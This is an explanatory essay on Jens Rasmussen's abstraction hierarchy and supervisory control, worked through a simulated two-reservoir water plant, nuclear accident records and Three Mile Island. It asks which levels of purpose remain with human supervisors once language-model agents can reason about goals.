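# Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy and the level of purpose left to human supervisors of AI

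## Supervising an automated system: the background

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it work and steps in when needed. Pilots do this when the autopilot flies the aircraft, as do control-room operators in power stations and chemical plants. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1926–2018) studied such operators for several decades, and from this work he developed the abstraction hierarchy, which describes a technical system on five levels, from its purpose down to its physical form. Engineers have since used the hierarchy to work out which parts of a job to automate, and they have usually left the upper levels, which cover purposes and priorities, to people.

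The term "supervisory" comes from an analogy with human organisations. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. How deeply the manager gets involved depends on how capable the staff are. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) drew this comparison in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, their report of a 1983 workshop in Florida with Rasmussen and eight other specialists. In the strict sense, they wrote, supervisory control requires a computer that closes a control loop. The computer reads its sensors, acts on the process, reads the sensors again and corrects itself without waiting for the person. They also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer only translates, condensing many measurements into one display or expanding one command into many small actions. The supervisor may not be able to tell the two apart,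 because everything passes through the computer in both cases.

Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. A nuclear power plant is a harder case. Its automatic safeguards insert control rods and inject coolant when something goes badly wrong, but people have to take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

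Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. The adjustments happen quickly, but the lessons may take a long time to affect the next plan. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that after automation the operator has to check that the automatic system is working correctly and, if it isn't, call someone more experienced or take over.

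Planning includes setting subgoals, but the supervisor sets them in light of task goals that come from elsewhere. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) drew the objectives in his diagrams as an input from outside the system. A power station operator decides whether to shut down or keep producing at reduced output while a colleague looks for a fault, but not whether the station should make electricity or how much risk its neighbours should bear. Choosing between shutdown and reduced output is still a choice about ends, and Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals.

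### Jens Rasmussen and Risø

Rasmussen received his engineering degree in Copenhagen in 1950. In 1956 he joined Risø, a nuclear research station north of Roskilde that Niels Bohr had just founded, later called Risø National Laboratory. He headed its Electronics Department, which supplied control equipment for other departments' experiments, from 1962 to 1987, according to a memorial tribute by Rouse, Sheridan and Pejtersen.

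Rasmussen's group started with the reliability of reactor instruments. Engineers in the 1960s treated reliability as a technical matter, but Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, points to two limits of technical design. A designer cannot list every combination of rare faults, and extra equipment to guard against a very rare fault may cost more than anyone will pay. A person in the control room can improvise in such cases, but can also make things worse. A 1976 report by Rasmussen and a colleague, which Kant quotes, called the human element "the imp of the system" because nobody can predict what an inventive person's mistakes will lead to.

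In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, Rasmussen (1969) wanted to find out where operators ran into trouble. He reviewed 29 serious accidents that the journal *Nuclear Safety* reported between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive material, and five in hot cells, the shielded rooms where people handle such material. Most began during non-routine work such as first operation, experiments or maintenance. About five began in routine operation, all from technical failures. Human actions set off roughly three quarters of the 29 accidents, but simple slips seemed to matter in only three. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all the cases the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known the state of the plant.

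The difficulty was mostly in working out what was going on. In a typical case at the reactors, a crew left the plant in an abnormal state after a repair or an experiment, and the operator at the console later failed to notice. Sometimes the display showed too little, and sometimes the operator didn't believe a reading because it pointed to a dangerous state that hardly ever occurred. Rasmussen compared this disbelief with that of the astronomer Lalande, who saw Neptune in 1795, half a century before its discovery, but took it for a star. When its position changed between two nights, Lalande crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second and carried on with his map, because he knew that stars do not shift like that.

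In about a third of the accidents, someone had departed from a prescribed procedure, and Rasmussen was sympathetic to them. Procedures that guard against a rare danger are a nuisance on ordinary days, so operators streamline them and the safety margin shrinks. But operators were in the plant partly because they could adapt. He wanted designers to give operators better information before anyone resorted to stricter administrative control.

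Twenty-nine cases is a small number, and Rasmussen said he could draw only very general conclusions from them, by subjective judgement. The sample may also have been biased, because reactors shut themselves down after many kinds of mistake, so simple slips might rarely have reached the accident record. Rasmussen recognised this and turned to around a hundred air accidents, since an aircraft has no automatic shut-down to catch a pilot's error. Simple slips played only a small part there too. Most of the failures happened in complicated, non-routine situations, typically a landing in bad weather, when the crew had to keep track of many things at once.

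According to Vicente (2001), in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, the group watched electronics technicians look for faults and power-station operators run their plant, tested a prototype digital console at a research reactor, and analysed more than 645 reports of human error from the nuclear and aviation industries. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, later described the whole effort as control engineering that had moved into psychology once he and his colleagues compared their designs with accident records.

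Conditions in the control room explain some of the drift. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, describe the usual picture of a control room during a disturbance, with thousands of instruments, hundreds of alarms and a couple of screaming horns. They borrow an earlier description of work in highly automated plants as "99% boredom and 1% horror". Operators find it hard to prepare for these disturbances. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, note that industrial processes respond slowly, so operators cannot simply try something and see what happens. The subsystems also affect one another, so a fault can spread along several paths. When a fault occurs, the normal procedures no longer apply, and operators have to work out a response quickly from their understanding of the plant.

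### Designer, operator and automatic system

Operators ended up with these situations more or less by default. Designers automated the functions with a clear structure and asked operators to cope with the rest, giving them some information about the system's goals and state and an education in the basics of the process. Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, called this approach "clearly inadequate", even where designers had put great effort into writing detailed instructions. They argued that the designer, the operator and the automatic control system share the work of controlling a plant, and that this work should be planned as a whole.

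The designer is included because, as Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) explain in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, the designer's decisions remain in the automatic system and in the operators' training. This holds even though the designer may have left the company years before anything goes wrong. When an automatic device shuts a reactor down because the pressure has passed a limit, it carries out a decision that an engineer made long ago about a situation the engineer could only imagine. Since no engineer can imagine every situation, the designer needs a "representative on site" who can take over competently. An operator who does so is in effect completing the design for one particular, perhaps very rare, case.

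Automatic shut-down also shows how the roles of the three parties overlap. Some events move too fast, or could do too much harm, for people to handle, so the designer automates the protection of the plant and leaves the operators to keep production going within the limits that the protection allows. In principle, the designer and the operators then have separate jobs, and neither needs to know much about the other's reasoning. But designers are rarely sure that the protection will always work, so they tell the operators to check that it acts properly and to intervene if it doesn't. The operators then have to judge when to override a safety system, and to do that well they need to know why the designer built it as it is.

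Supervisors seldom know why a system was designed as it was. Manuals explain how the equipment works, but according to Rasmussen and Goodstein, the reasons behind it are often just company habit or the designer's preference. Anyone who asks the supplier may have to search the minutes of old project meetings because the person who knew the answer has changed jobs.

Written emergency procedures have much the same problem. The designer picks some typical events, such as a small or a large break in a steam pipe, and writes instructions for each. Real events vary far more than these categories, and the available equipment depends on maintenance schedules and on whether the last repair went well. Rasmussen and Goodstein concluded that an operator who merely carries out the designer's plan will be unreliable, and that operators should treat instructions as recommendations to adapt. They added that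 the designer can give the operator neutral facts, advice or direct orders through the computer, and that the form of the message helps to determine who is responsible for what happens next.

### A plant with two reservoirs

The running example is a small water plant based on DURESS (DUal REservoir System Simulation), a computer simulation that Vicente and Rasmussen used to try out their ideas about display design. DURESS is much simpler than a real plant but considerably more complex than the usual laboratory task.

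The plant has two reservoirs. The first must supply water at 40 °C and the second at 20 °C, and each must hold enough water to meet an outflow rate set by someone outside the plant. Water enters through two feedwater streams, each with one pump and three valves, and either stream can supply one or both reservoirs. Each reservoir has its own heater. The operator therefore has ten controls: two pumps that are either on or off, six adjustable valves and two adjustable heaters.

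Every part of the plant responds with a delay, so an operator who opens a valve has to wait to see the result, and the change takes more time to reach other parts. Some mistakes, such as heating an empty reservoir or letting a full one overflow, cause damage. The second stream is used in normal operation and also serves as a backup. If a pump fails, the operator can re-route water from the working stream to feed both reservoirs.

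In the original simulation, the operator sets each of these parts by hand. If an automatic controller sets them instead, the operator becomes a supervisor who gives the controller its targets, watches the levels and temperatures, and steps in if a valve jams. The designer also influences how the system runs, by choosing to include two interchangeable streams and by setting any limits on the controller.

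Suppose that one pump fails when demand is high, and the remaining stream cannot fully supply both reservoirs. The set temperatures and demanded flows don't determine which reservoir should go short, because the plant can no longer meet them all. Whoever decides has to know what the water from each reservoir is for and how much it matters to the people who receive it.

### What language-model agents change

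A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including plans, explanations and computer code. A language-model agent connects such a model to tools so that the software can plan, decide and act over many steps with little human supervision (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* defines AI agents more generally, as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools to achieve specific goals and adapt to changing input.

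Controllers in the 1980s had to be given their goals as numbers. Sheridan and Hennessy reported a general belief that human supervisors were far better than any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances, and they attributed this partly to engineers' inability to quantify the control criteria or write the system's equations. If nobody can say in numbers how bad a cold shower in one building is compared with a dry tap in another, an optimal controller has nothing to optimise, and a person must weigh the two. A language-model agent can work without those numbers. A person can tell it in ordinary words who uses the water and ask which reservoir should go short, and it will answer and give reasons.

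If people were left the goals because machines could not reason about goals, what are they left with once machines can?

If a machine cannot reason about a purpose, that is one reason to leave the purpose to its human supervisors, but better machines can remove that reason. Authority to set the purpose is a separate matter. The manager of a water plant may be entitled to decide which customers come first, even if a machine would rank them more sensibly. But having that authority does not make a person able to use it well. An operator may have every right to decide which reservoir gets less water and still, after a year of watching a controller that never needed help, could decide badly in the ten minutes before one runs dry.

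## The five levels from purpose to physical form

An engineer can describe the water plant as a service that delivers water at two temperatures, or as two pumps, six valves, two heaters and some pipe. Both descriptions are true. Rasmussen's hierarchy contains five such descriptions, ordered from purpose to physical form. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) defines the levels most fully, drawing on field studies in process plants, electronics workshops, libraries, hospitals and factories. Vicente and Rasmussen described the two-reservoir simulation at each level.

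The top level, functional purpose, is what the system is for and the limits it has to respect. People describe it in terms of the world outside the system, such as customers, competitors and the law. For example, a power company has to meet its customers' demand for electricity at a competitive price while obeying safety and pollution rules. The water plant has to meet its two set temperatures and the demanded flows without spilling or boiling the water or damaging the equipment.

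One level down, abstract function covers the flows and balances that determine whether the system meets its purpose, and the priorities among them. Mass, energy, information, people and money are the concepts at this level, and they are not specific to any industry. An engineer can follow energy through a boiler, a turbine and a generator, although the three machines have little else in common. In the water plant, each reservoir has a mass balance and an energy balance. Water flows in, collects and flows out. Energy arrives with the incoming water and from the heater, and it leaves with the outgoing water.

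Generalized function is the level of standard jobs such as cooling, heating, pumping and storing. In a company, these jobs include marketing, purchasing and maintenance. At this level, an engineer compares pumps by their capacity, pressure and power consumption, regardless of how they work inside. If a plant runs out of cooling pumps, a fire hydrant may keep the water circulating, and Rasmussen and colleagues wanted operators to see such substitutes when looking for a solution. The generalized functions of the water plant are supplying, storing and removing water and heat. Cold feedwater is a source of both water and cooling.

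The level of physical function describes the particular machines. A centrifugal pump moves water with a spinning impeller, while a piston pump pushes it out of a cavity, and an operator has to control the two differently even when they do the same job. The water plant's pumps, valves and heaters belong at this level, and they are the only things the operator can act on directly. To change a reservoir's energy balance, for example, the operator adjusts a heater or a valve and waits for the balance to shift.

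Physical form, the bottom level, covers the equipment's location, appearance, composition and condition. A technician needs this information to find the right valve, but people usually decide at a higher level what to look for. Rasmussen and colleagues observe that someone looking for a cup normally wants something to drink from, and that its shape or colour matters only if they need a particular one. Vicente and Rasmussen left physical form out of their diagram of the simulated plant because this level has the same components as the one above, described by layout and appearance.

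Every level describes the same plant. Someone who moves up from the valves to the mass balance loses detail, such as the make of each valve, but learns how all the flows relate to one another, which nobody could discover by inspecting a single valve.

### Means and ends

A means-ends link connects an item on one level to the purpose it serves on the level above and to the means of achieving it on the level below. Vicente and Rasmussen explain the link with three questions. The "what" is whatever the operator is thinking about. The answer to "why" is one level up, and the answer to "how" is one level down. If the operator is thinking about heating the first reservoir, the reason is that the energy balance needs a source, and the means is the heater. If the operator starts from the heater, heating is the reason.

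The links branch in both directions. Either feedwater stream, or both together, can supply a reservoir, so one purpose can have many arrangements behind it. A single stream can also serve many purposes, because it affects both the amount of water in the reservoir and its temperature. Choosing between two pumps that move the same amount of water can affect noise, maintenance and power consumption. Rasmussen and colleagues wrote that human decisions are necessary only because of this many-to-many mapping. There would be nothing to choose if every purpose had exactly one means and every means served only one purpose. The branching explains why a decision is needed, but a machine that can compare the options could in principle make it.

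Vicente and Rasmussen found three places where the links cross in the simulated plant. First, temperature depends on how much energy a given mass of water holds, so an operator who adds water to raise the level may also change the temperature. No redesign can avoid this as long as the users care about both the amount of water and its temperature. Second, each feedwater stream carries both water and energy into a reservoir. Separate equipment for water and energy could in principle remove this crossing. Third, the reservoirs share the streams, so an operator who adjusts a valve for one reservoir may change the flow into the other. A designer could prevent that by giving each reservoir its own stream, but the plant would lose the backup that sharing provides.

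These crossings cause operators much the same problem, in that a change in one place has an unwanted effect in another. However, they differ in how much anyone can do about them.

The level of a description doesn't depend on how much of the system it covers. An operator who turns from a whole feedwater stream to one of its valves has moved from whole to part but is still at the level of physical function. Similarly, an engineer can draw up an energy balance for one reservoir or for the entire plant. The hierarchy therefore has two dimensions, one from purpose to physical form and the other from whole to part.

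People who face an unfamiliar problem typically move along both dimensions. They can start with the purposes of the whole plant, see which one is in trouble, and then move down to only the parts that serve it. They don't have to examine every component, which would be overwhelming in a large plant.

Systems also differ in the level at which their parts have to fit together closely. Rasmussen and colleagues give the example of a bridge, whose parts have to match in physical form. In a power station, the burners, boilers, turbines and generators have to keep pace with one another at the level of physical function. Energy that one stage doesn't pass on builds up as heat or pressure and can cause an accident. The coordination is so tight and fast that in practice only automatic control can manage it, so the case for automating this lower level rests on speed, regardless of how well people understand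 it. Offices and workshops only have to match their general functions over a longer period, because queues and piles of stock absorb the differences. A chain of shops may need to coordinate little more than its money.

### Reasons and causes

Faults spread upward through the levels. If the wall of the first reservoir cracks, its physical form changes. The vessel then leaks, so it stores water and heat less well, its stocks of mass and energy fall, and the plant may eventually fail to supply its users. Vicente and Rasmussen use a similar leak to show this.

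The reasons for a plant's design run the other way. The heater is there to supply heat, the heat is needed for the energy balance, and the energy balance matters because the users want water at 40 °C. An engineer who knew everything about the metal in the heater could work out what happens when current flows through it, but not that somebody wants a bath. Knowing that somebody wants a bath would not tell the engineer that the reservoir wall has cracked, either.

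A cracked vessel obeys the laws of physics as well as a sound one does. The crack can be called a fault only by someone who knows that the vessel should hold water, and holes in a shower head are not a defect. Likewise, water at 37 °C is a fault in the first reservoir because someone wants it at 40 °C, and it would be a worse fault in the second, where the target is 20 °C. If the users of the first reservoir decided that anything above 35 °C was acceptable, their fault would disappear without any change to the plant.

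The higher levels give the reasons for the lower ones, but people can seldom deduce a working arrangement from its purpose. Rasmussen and colleagues give the example of a trade union that wants both high pay and decent working conditions for its members. Many arrangements might serve those goals, and people find the good ones largely by trying things and keeping what works. In a stable environment, the successful practices become rules, which staff can follow for a long time without thinking about the goals. Rasmussen and colleagues compare this with biological evolution, in which survival shapes how animals behave but doesn't directly control any particular act.

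### A missing 100 kilowatts

Balances are useful in diagnosis because mass and energy don't vanish when equipment breaks. Suppose that 8 kilograms of water pass through the first reservoir every second, entering at 10 °C, and that the water has to leave at 40 °C. It takes about 4.18 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. If the plant is running steadily and loses no heat, the heater therefore has to supply

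8 × 4.18 × (40 − 10) ≈ 1,003 kW.

The power meter shows that the heater is drawing this much, but the outlet thermometer reads 37 °C. Water warmed by only 27 degrees carries away 8 × 4.18 × 27 ≈ 903 kW, which leaves about 100 kW of the heater's output unaccounted for.

The heater is drawing enough power for 40 °C, so the balance rules out a setting that is too low, which an operator might suspect from the thermometer alone. Either some of the energy is going elsewhere, or at least one of the readings is wrong. The insulation may have failed, letting heat escape into the room. The feedwater may be entering at 7 °C instead of 10 °C. The flowmeter may be reading low, with the true flow about 8.9 kilograms per second. Or the outlet thermometer may be reading three degrees low, in which case the users are getting water at the temperature they requested.

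There may also be nothing wrong. The calculation assumes that the reservoir's temperature has settled. If the reservoir holds 4,000 kilograms of water and is still warming up, 100 kW will raise its temperature by about a third of a degree per minute at first. The missing energy is then in the reservoir, and the operator only has to wait.

The mass balance helps with cases that the energy balance leaves open. Suppose the reservoir leaks 1 kilogram per second and an automatic controller lets in extra feedwater to keep the level constant. The heater now has to warm 9 kilograms per second with the same power, so the temperature settles at about 36.7 °C, a rise of about 26.7 degrees (1,003 ÷ (9 × 4.18)). The level looks normal, and the flow to the users is still 8 kilograms per second. An operator who used that flow in the energy balance would find about 110 kW missing and might take the heater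 apart. Comparing the inflow with the outflow would show that 1 kilogram per second is leaving by another route.

Vicente and Rasmussen describe a similar search for the cause of an unexpected change in the temperature of the first reservoir. The operator first checks whether the amount of water has changed, which would point to the mass balance. If it hasn't, the operator turns to the energy balance and asks whether the temperature change came from the inputs or the output. If it came from the inputs, the operator asks whether the heater or the incoming water caused it. Each answer rules out a large part of the plant before anyone starts work on the equipment.

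The energy balance can establish that 100 kW is missing, but to find out where it went, a technician then has to go down to the equipment and test the thermometer, inspect the insulation or measure the temperature of the feedwater. Deciding what to do in the meantime requires moving up the hierarchy. Whether to keep supplying water at 37 °C or shut the reservoir for repairs depends on what the users need the water for, which the energy balance doesn't show.

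### Where the levels came from

Rasmussen identified the levels by studying verbal protocols, which are records of people talking through a task as they do it. The protocols came from computer repair and the control of process plants. The speakers changed vocabulary as they worked. A technician looking for a fault in a computer would work out from the machine's purpose how the information should flow, then turn to the physical components to explain why it didn't.

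*Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (Lorin, 2022) describes the same shift in work on a system that releases new versions of software. When a colleague asks how to add a trial run before a release, Lorin answers in terms of function, explaining which setting to use and what the system will then do. When an alarm goes off, Lorin starts at the lowest level and first asks whether somebody has just changed the code.

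Records like these are good evidence that people describe one machine in several vocabularies and switch between them during a single diagnosis. They are weaker evidence for exactly five levels, because an analyst has to sort the statements into groups, and another analyst might end up with four or seven. The records are also incomplete. Operators who talked through the start-up of thermal power stations were doing several tasks at once, and they mostly reported what they knew at a given moment and said little about how they had worked it out. Researchers therefore had to move back and forth between the protocols and their interpretation, and check the result with other experimental methods.

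Vicente and Rasmussen justify the hierarchy differently. They call it a normative model, meaning that it sets out how an operator should think about the plant when solving a problem, because it describes how the plant actually works. The protocols matter less on this view, since the equations for mass and energy hold in the simulated plant even if no operator has ever thought in those terms. This is a good defence of the balances but a weaker one of the number of levels. It also can't establish that operators would do better if they saw all the levels on a screen; that question needs experiments with displays.

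### Causal and intentional systems

Most of the examples so far are machines. In *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, Rasmussen (1985) distinguished causal systems like these from intentional systems and formal games, and he and his colleagues later explained the distinction in detail. The designers of a causal system arrange its materials so that the laws of nature produce the result they want. An operator can predict what the system will do by reasoning upward from its components.

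Intentional systems obey the laws of nature too, but they adapt and reorganise themselves so much that nobody could work out their behaviour from the parts in time to act. It is more practical to predict what such a system will do from its goals, its surroundings and its abilities. A chess player, for example, knows from the rules which moves are possible, but has to guess at the opponent's strategy to predict the next one. Formal systems, such as logic puzzles and proofs in geometry, have only one level, with a starting point, a target and a set of permitted moves.

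Rasmussen and colleagues thought this might explain why, as the management researcher Henry Mintzberg had found, top executives prefer meetings, and even gossip, to statistics and status reports. Gossip may be the best available guide to what people currently want, even though it is a poor guide to physical facts such as the temperature of a reservoir. Rasmussen and colleagues also listed computer programs and expert systems, which are programs that apply the stored knowledge of specialists, as examples of complex and autonomous systems that people have to predict from the intentions behind them.

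They also cited an experiment by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. Participants saw four cards and had to pick the ones they needed to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. In experiments of this kind, only about 13 percent typically choose correctly. About 70 percent get the same problem right when the rule is that a supervisor must sign the back of any bill above $50. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, people do better with the bills because they can reason downward from the purpose of the signature. That is plausible, but people may just be more used to bills than to cards with vowels on them. Either way, the experiment isn't evidence for any particular number of levels.

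The distinction changes what belongs on the second level. In a power station, abstract function consists largely of mass and energy, which nature conserves. In a hospital, it includes the measures used to set priorities and the flows of patients, staff and money. Rasmussen and colleagues remark that these flows balance only by human convention, since people don't normally kill one another or burn money. The table below abridges their entries for a hospital and a manufacturing company.

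| Level | Hospital | Manufacturing company |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Curing and caring for patients, research, and public opinion, within economic, legal and ethical limits | Policies on finance, markets and staff; business law; union agreements |
| Abstract function | Flow of patients and funds; chance of a cure; speed against side effects; suffering; cost | Flow of money, materials, equipment and staff |
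| Generalized function | Diagnosis, surgery, medication, board and lodging | Product development, production, purchasing, sales, hiring |
| Physical function | Particular treatments, ways of monitoring patients, working of the equipment | Processes of particular machines, accounting tools, interviews |
| Physical form | Patients, staff, buildings, stocks of medicine | Location and specifications of machines, buildings and materials |

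Abstract function includes both quantities that anyone can check, such as the energy in a reservoir, and priorities that somebody has to set, such as how much suffering a small chance of a cure is worth. Two doctors who agree on all the facts may still disagree about such a priority. Anyone who proposes to leave this level to people, or to hand it to a machine, therefore has to specify whether they mean the quantities or the priorities.

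Many systems are both causal and intentional. Hollnagel, then at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, argued that a decision-making system made up of people and machines has to count as both. The water plant becomes such a system once its operators and users are included. After a pump failure, for instance, the size of the shortage can be calculated from the mass balance, but who goes short of water depends on people's aims.

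### Lind's criticism

Morten Lind, who had written with Rasmussen about control rooms in the early 1980s, came to think that the hierarchy had serious methodological and conceptual problems. In *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003), he used examples from power plants to argue that Rasmussen had defined the levels and the relations between them too vaguely. He also wanted to drop the fixed number of levels, and thought modelers should pay more attention to working out which levels a particular plant needs.

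The phrase "means-ends link" is vague because it covers three different relations in the simulated water plant. The heater is a means of heating. The link between the temperature goal and the two balances is closer to a definition, because the water's temperature follows from its energy and mass. The location of a pump is hardly a means to the pump's operation, since it is just another fact about the same pump.

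Lorin applied the levels to both a car and the software system. The car's abstract functions include the transfer of power from its source to the wheels and the transfer of information from the accelerator, which is close to what Rasmussen meant. For the software's abstract functions, Lorin lists a control loop that checks whether each new version is ready to move on and a subsystem that records new versions as they arrive. By the 1990 definitions, these look more like generalized functions. The second level should perhaps contain the flow of versions through the stages of testing and the priority of a quick release over a safe one, though the definitions leave room for Lorin's reading.

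Rasmussen and his colleagues had already conceded part of the criticism, writing that the levels depend on human conventions and that no law of nature fixes them. Vicente and Rasmussen added that the choice of levels depends on what the observer knows and wants to control, although some systems seem to have natural levels. They did not regard the hierarchy as a mature formalism. A convention can still be a good one, as with the scale of a map, which walkers and pilots have reason to choose differently. But five levels then have to be defended as useful, and whether they are might vary from one kind of system to another.

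Defenders have a firmer reply for physical plants, because the equations of the simulated plant define exactly how mass, energy and temperature depend on one another. An analyst can therefore be precise about the second level even if the general definition is loose. Lind acknowledged that any attempt to clarify the hierarchy would reduce the range of work to which people could apply it. His own flow models, which a computer can use for diagnosis, are relatively precise, but a designer who wants to compare a hospital with a factory may prefer the looser scheme.

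The looseness does matter for any rule that assigns the upper two levels to people and the lower three to machines. If two competent analysts can put the same task on different levels, such a rule won't settle who should do it. They would have to argue about what the task requires, what could go wrong and who has to answer for it.

Plants that contain automatic controllers are also hard to describe in the hierarchy. Lind, in *Means and ends of control*, noted that other researchers had modified the hierarchy to get around this difficulty, but he considered it a deep problem for means-ends analysis in general. In the leaking reservoir example, the level controller is equipment with a location and a power supply, so it seems to belong in the description of the plant. Yet it also acts on the plant, as an operator would, and has its own target. If analysts leave it out, they lose the device that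 hid the leak, but including it puts something that controls the plant into a description meant to cover only the thing under control.

### Levels, ranks and steps

Vicente and Rasmussen point out that hierarchies can rest on many relations, including size, time scale and authority, and that this one rests on means and ends. Its levels therefore do not correspond to ranks in an organization. A hospital director who inspects the site of a new building is dealing with physical form, and a nurse who decides which of two patients to see first is setting a priority.

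Researchers have mostly used the levels to explain how individuals behave, but *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* (2006) applied them to two teams that ran energy distribution networks. The levels are separate from ranks, though the two are especially easy to confuse in a team. Even if the most senior member spends the day on purposes and the most junior on cables, that reflects how the team has divided its work. Another team could run the same network and divide the work differently, and the five levels would stay the same.

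Rasmussen and colleagues treated the division of work as a separate subject. Their scheme for analysing a workplace has seven points of view, one of which is the means-ends description of the work domain. Others cover the decisions the work requires, the roles of the people involved and how management coordinates them. An analyst could fill in all five levels for the water plant and still not know whether an operator, a manager or a machine should decide which reservoir goes short.

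The levels aren't steps in a task either. An operator starting up the plant may open a valve, check a temperature, look up how much water the users want and go back to the valve, moving between levels several times in a minute. Another operator may use a different order. A designer relying on a traditional task analysis would build the controls and displays around one sequence. Vicente and Rasmussen left sequences out of the hierarchy so operators could choose their own, including in situations no designer had foreseen.

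## Skills, rules and knowledge: a different scale

In 1983 Rasmussen classified behaviour as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based. An operator at the water plant can open the same valve in any of these three ways. Someone who has worked there for years relies on skill, turning the wheel while chatting and unable to say afterwards how far it went round. A newcomer follows a rule, opening the valve because that is the next step in the start-up procedure. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault relies on knowledge, and may open it only after working out what the extra water will do to the temperature. In all three cases the valve stays at the level of physical function, and only the way the operator controls the action changes.

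Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised movement, such as cycling or handwriting, that runs without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. People have no time to notice and correct errors in fast movements, so they rely on an internal picture of how their body and surroundings will behave. Rasmussen cited an experiment in which people tracked a swinging target. Somewhere between half a swing and one full swing per second, they stopped correcting errors and began producing the whole pattern of movement themselves. People can still consciously adjust their performance in a general way, as when a driver decides to take care on a slippery road.

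In rule-based behaviour, a person combines skilled routines by following a stored rule. The rule may come from experience, a colleague, a written procedure or a problem the person once solved by thinking. People can usually report their rules, but they can't explain a skill such as keeping a bicycle upright. They often leave the goal unstated, since a familiar situation triggers the rule and they have kept it because it worked before. The boundary between rule-based and skill-based behaviour is blurred and depends on the person's training and attention.

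Knowledge-based behaviour begins when people have no rule that fits the situation. They have to state the goal explicitly, think of plans and test each plan against the goal, either by trial and error or by predicting its effects with a mental model, which is an internal representation of how the system works. "Knowledge-based" here means reasoning from an understanding of the system, so the name is a little misleading, since skills and rules contain knowledge too.

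Reasoning is not always the best way to act. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, cite an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied more than ten times as much as those made by eye, and some were wildly wrong. Reasoning is slow and error-prone, but it can deal with situations nobody has met before.

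### One flowmeter, three uses

Skill-based behaviour uses information as signals, which are continuous quantities that guide movement. Rule-based behaviour uses signs, which trigger or modify stored actions and get their meaning from convention or past experience. Knowledge-based behaviour uses symbols, which stand for properties of the system within a model of how the system works, so a person can reason or calculate with them.

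Rasmussen showed that one flowmeter can provide signals, signs and symbols. When an operator adjusts the flow by hand, continually closing the gap between the pointer and the set point, the reading is a signal. At other times the operator only checks the meter and makes a stock response, and the reading is a sign. If the valve is open and the pointer is off its mark, the operator adjusts the flow. If the valve is closed and the meter still shows some flow, the operator recalibrates the meter. If the meter shows the same flow after recalibration, the operator may start to wonder what could make water move through a closed valve, and suspect a leak. The unchanged reading is then a symbol.

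Rasmussen concluded that how people use a display depends on what they intend and expect, not just on its form. In the leaking reservoir, for example, the controller lets in extra water to keep the level normal. An operator who reads that level as a sign will take it to mean that all is well, while one who reads it as a symbol can ask how much water it takes to keep the level there.

### Looking for a rule at Three Mile Island

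In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and its core partly melted. Rasmussen quoted two operators' testimony to Congress. One of them, Edward Frederick, said the instruments were designed for accidents the designers had anticipated and could mislead operators in any other kind. He had seen a high level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and thought the system held too much water. "I was interpreting the gage based on the emergency procedure," he said.

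His colleague Craig Faust said the crew considered several procedures, looking for one that covered what was happening. That procedure had "not been written, in fact," he said, and the crew were still trying to work out which one to follow.

Vicente and Rasmussen explain that the operators had learned to judge the total amount of cooling water from the pressurizer level, which worked as long as the system was in its usual state. Once the water reached boiling conditions and pockets of steam formed, the level no longer showed how much water there was. The operators didn't know the limits of their rule and kept using it. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap and say the display should have shown directly that the water had reached boiling conditions.

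Frederick and Faust testified after a disaster and had good reason to blame the instruments and procedures, so their accounts of their own thinking call for some caution. But the physics of the gauge supports Frederick's account. Faust's testimony is perhaps more worrying for a designer, because a better gauge won't help a crew who keep looking for the right page in the manual.

### The decision ladder

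Rasmussen had already mapped the steps such a crew would need to take. Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, assumed that the basic sequence was the one a novice would have to follow, and described trained operators by the steps they left out. He drew this sequence, the decision ladder, with one side going up for analysing the situation and the other coming down for planning what to do. Activities such as observing or planning alternate with states of knowledge, which are the results of one activity that the next one uses. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, attached a question to most of the steps.

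Suppose again that one pump in the water plant fails when demand is high. An alarm alerts the operator, who looks around the panel to find out what is happening and observes, say, that one stream has stopped and both reservoir levels are falling. From these observations, the operator identifies the state of the plant, which is that a pump has failed and the other stream is now feeding both reservoirs alone. The operator then works out that the remaining stream can't meet both demands and that a reservoir will be damaged if it runs dry with its heater on.

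If these effects call for different actions, the operator reaches the top of the ladder and must choose which goal to pursue. Fully supplying the first reservoir leaves the second short, and sharing the water leaves both sets of users without enough. Rasmussen's operator decides by evaluating "performance criteria", by which he meant the operator's own view of what others expect on cost, risk, efficiency and dependability. The operator chooses the goal, but largely by interpreting other people's wishes.

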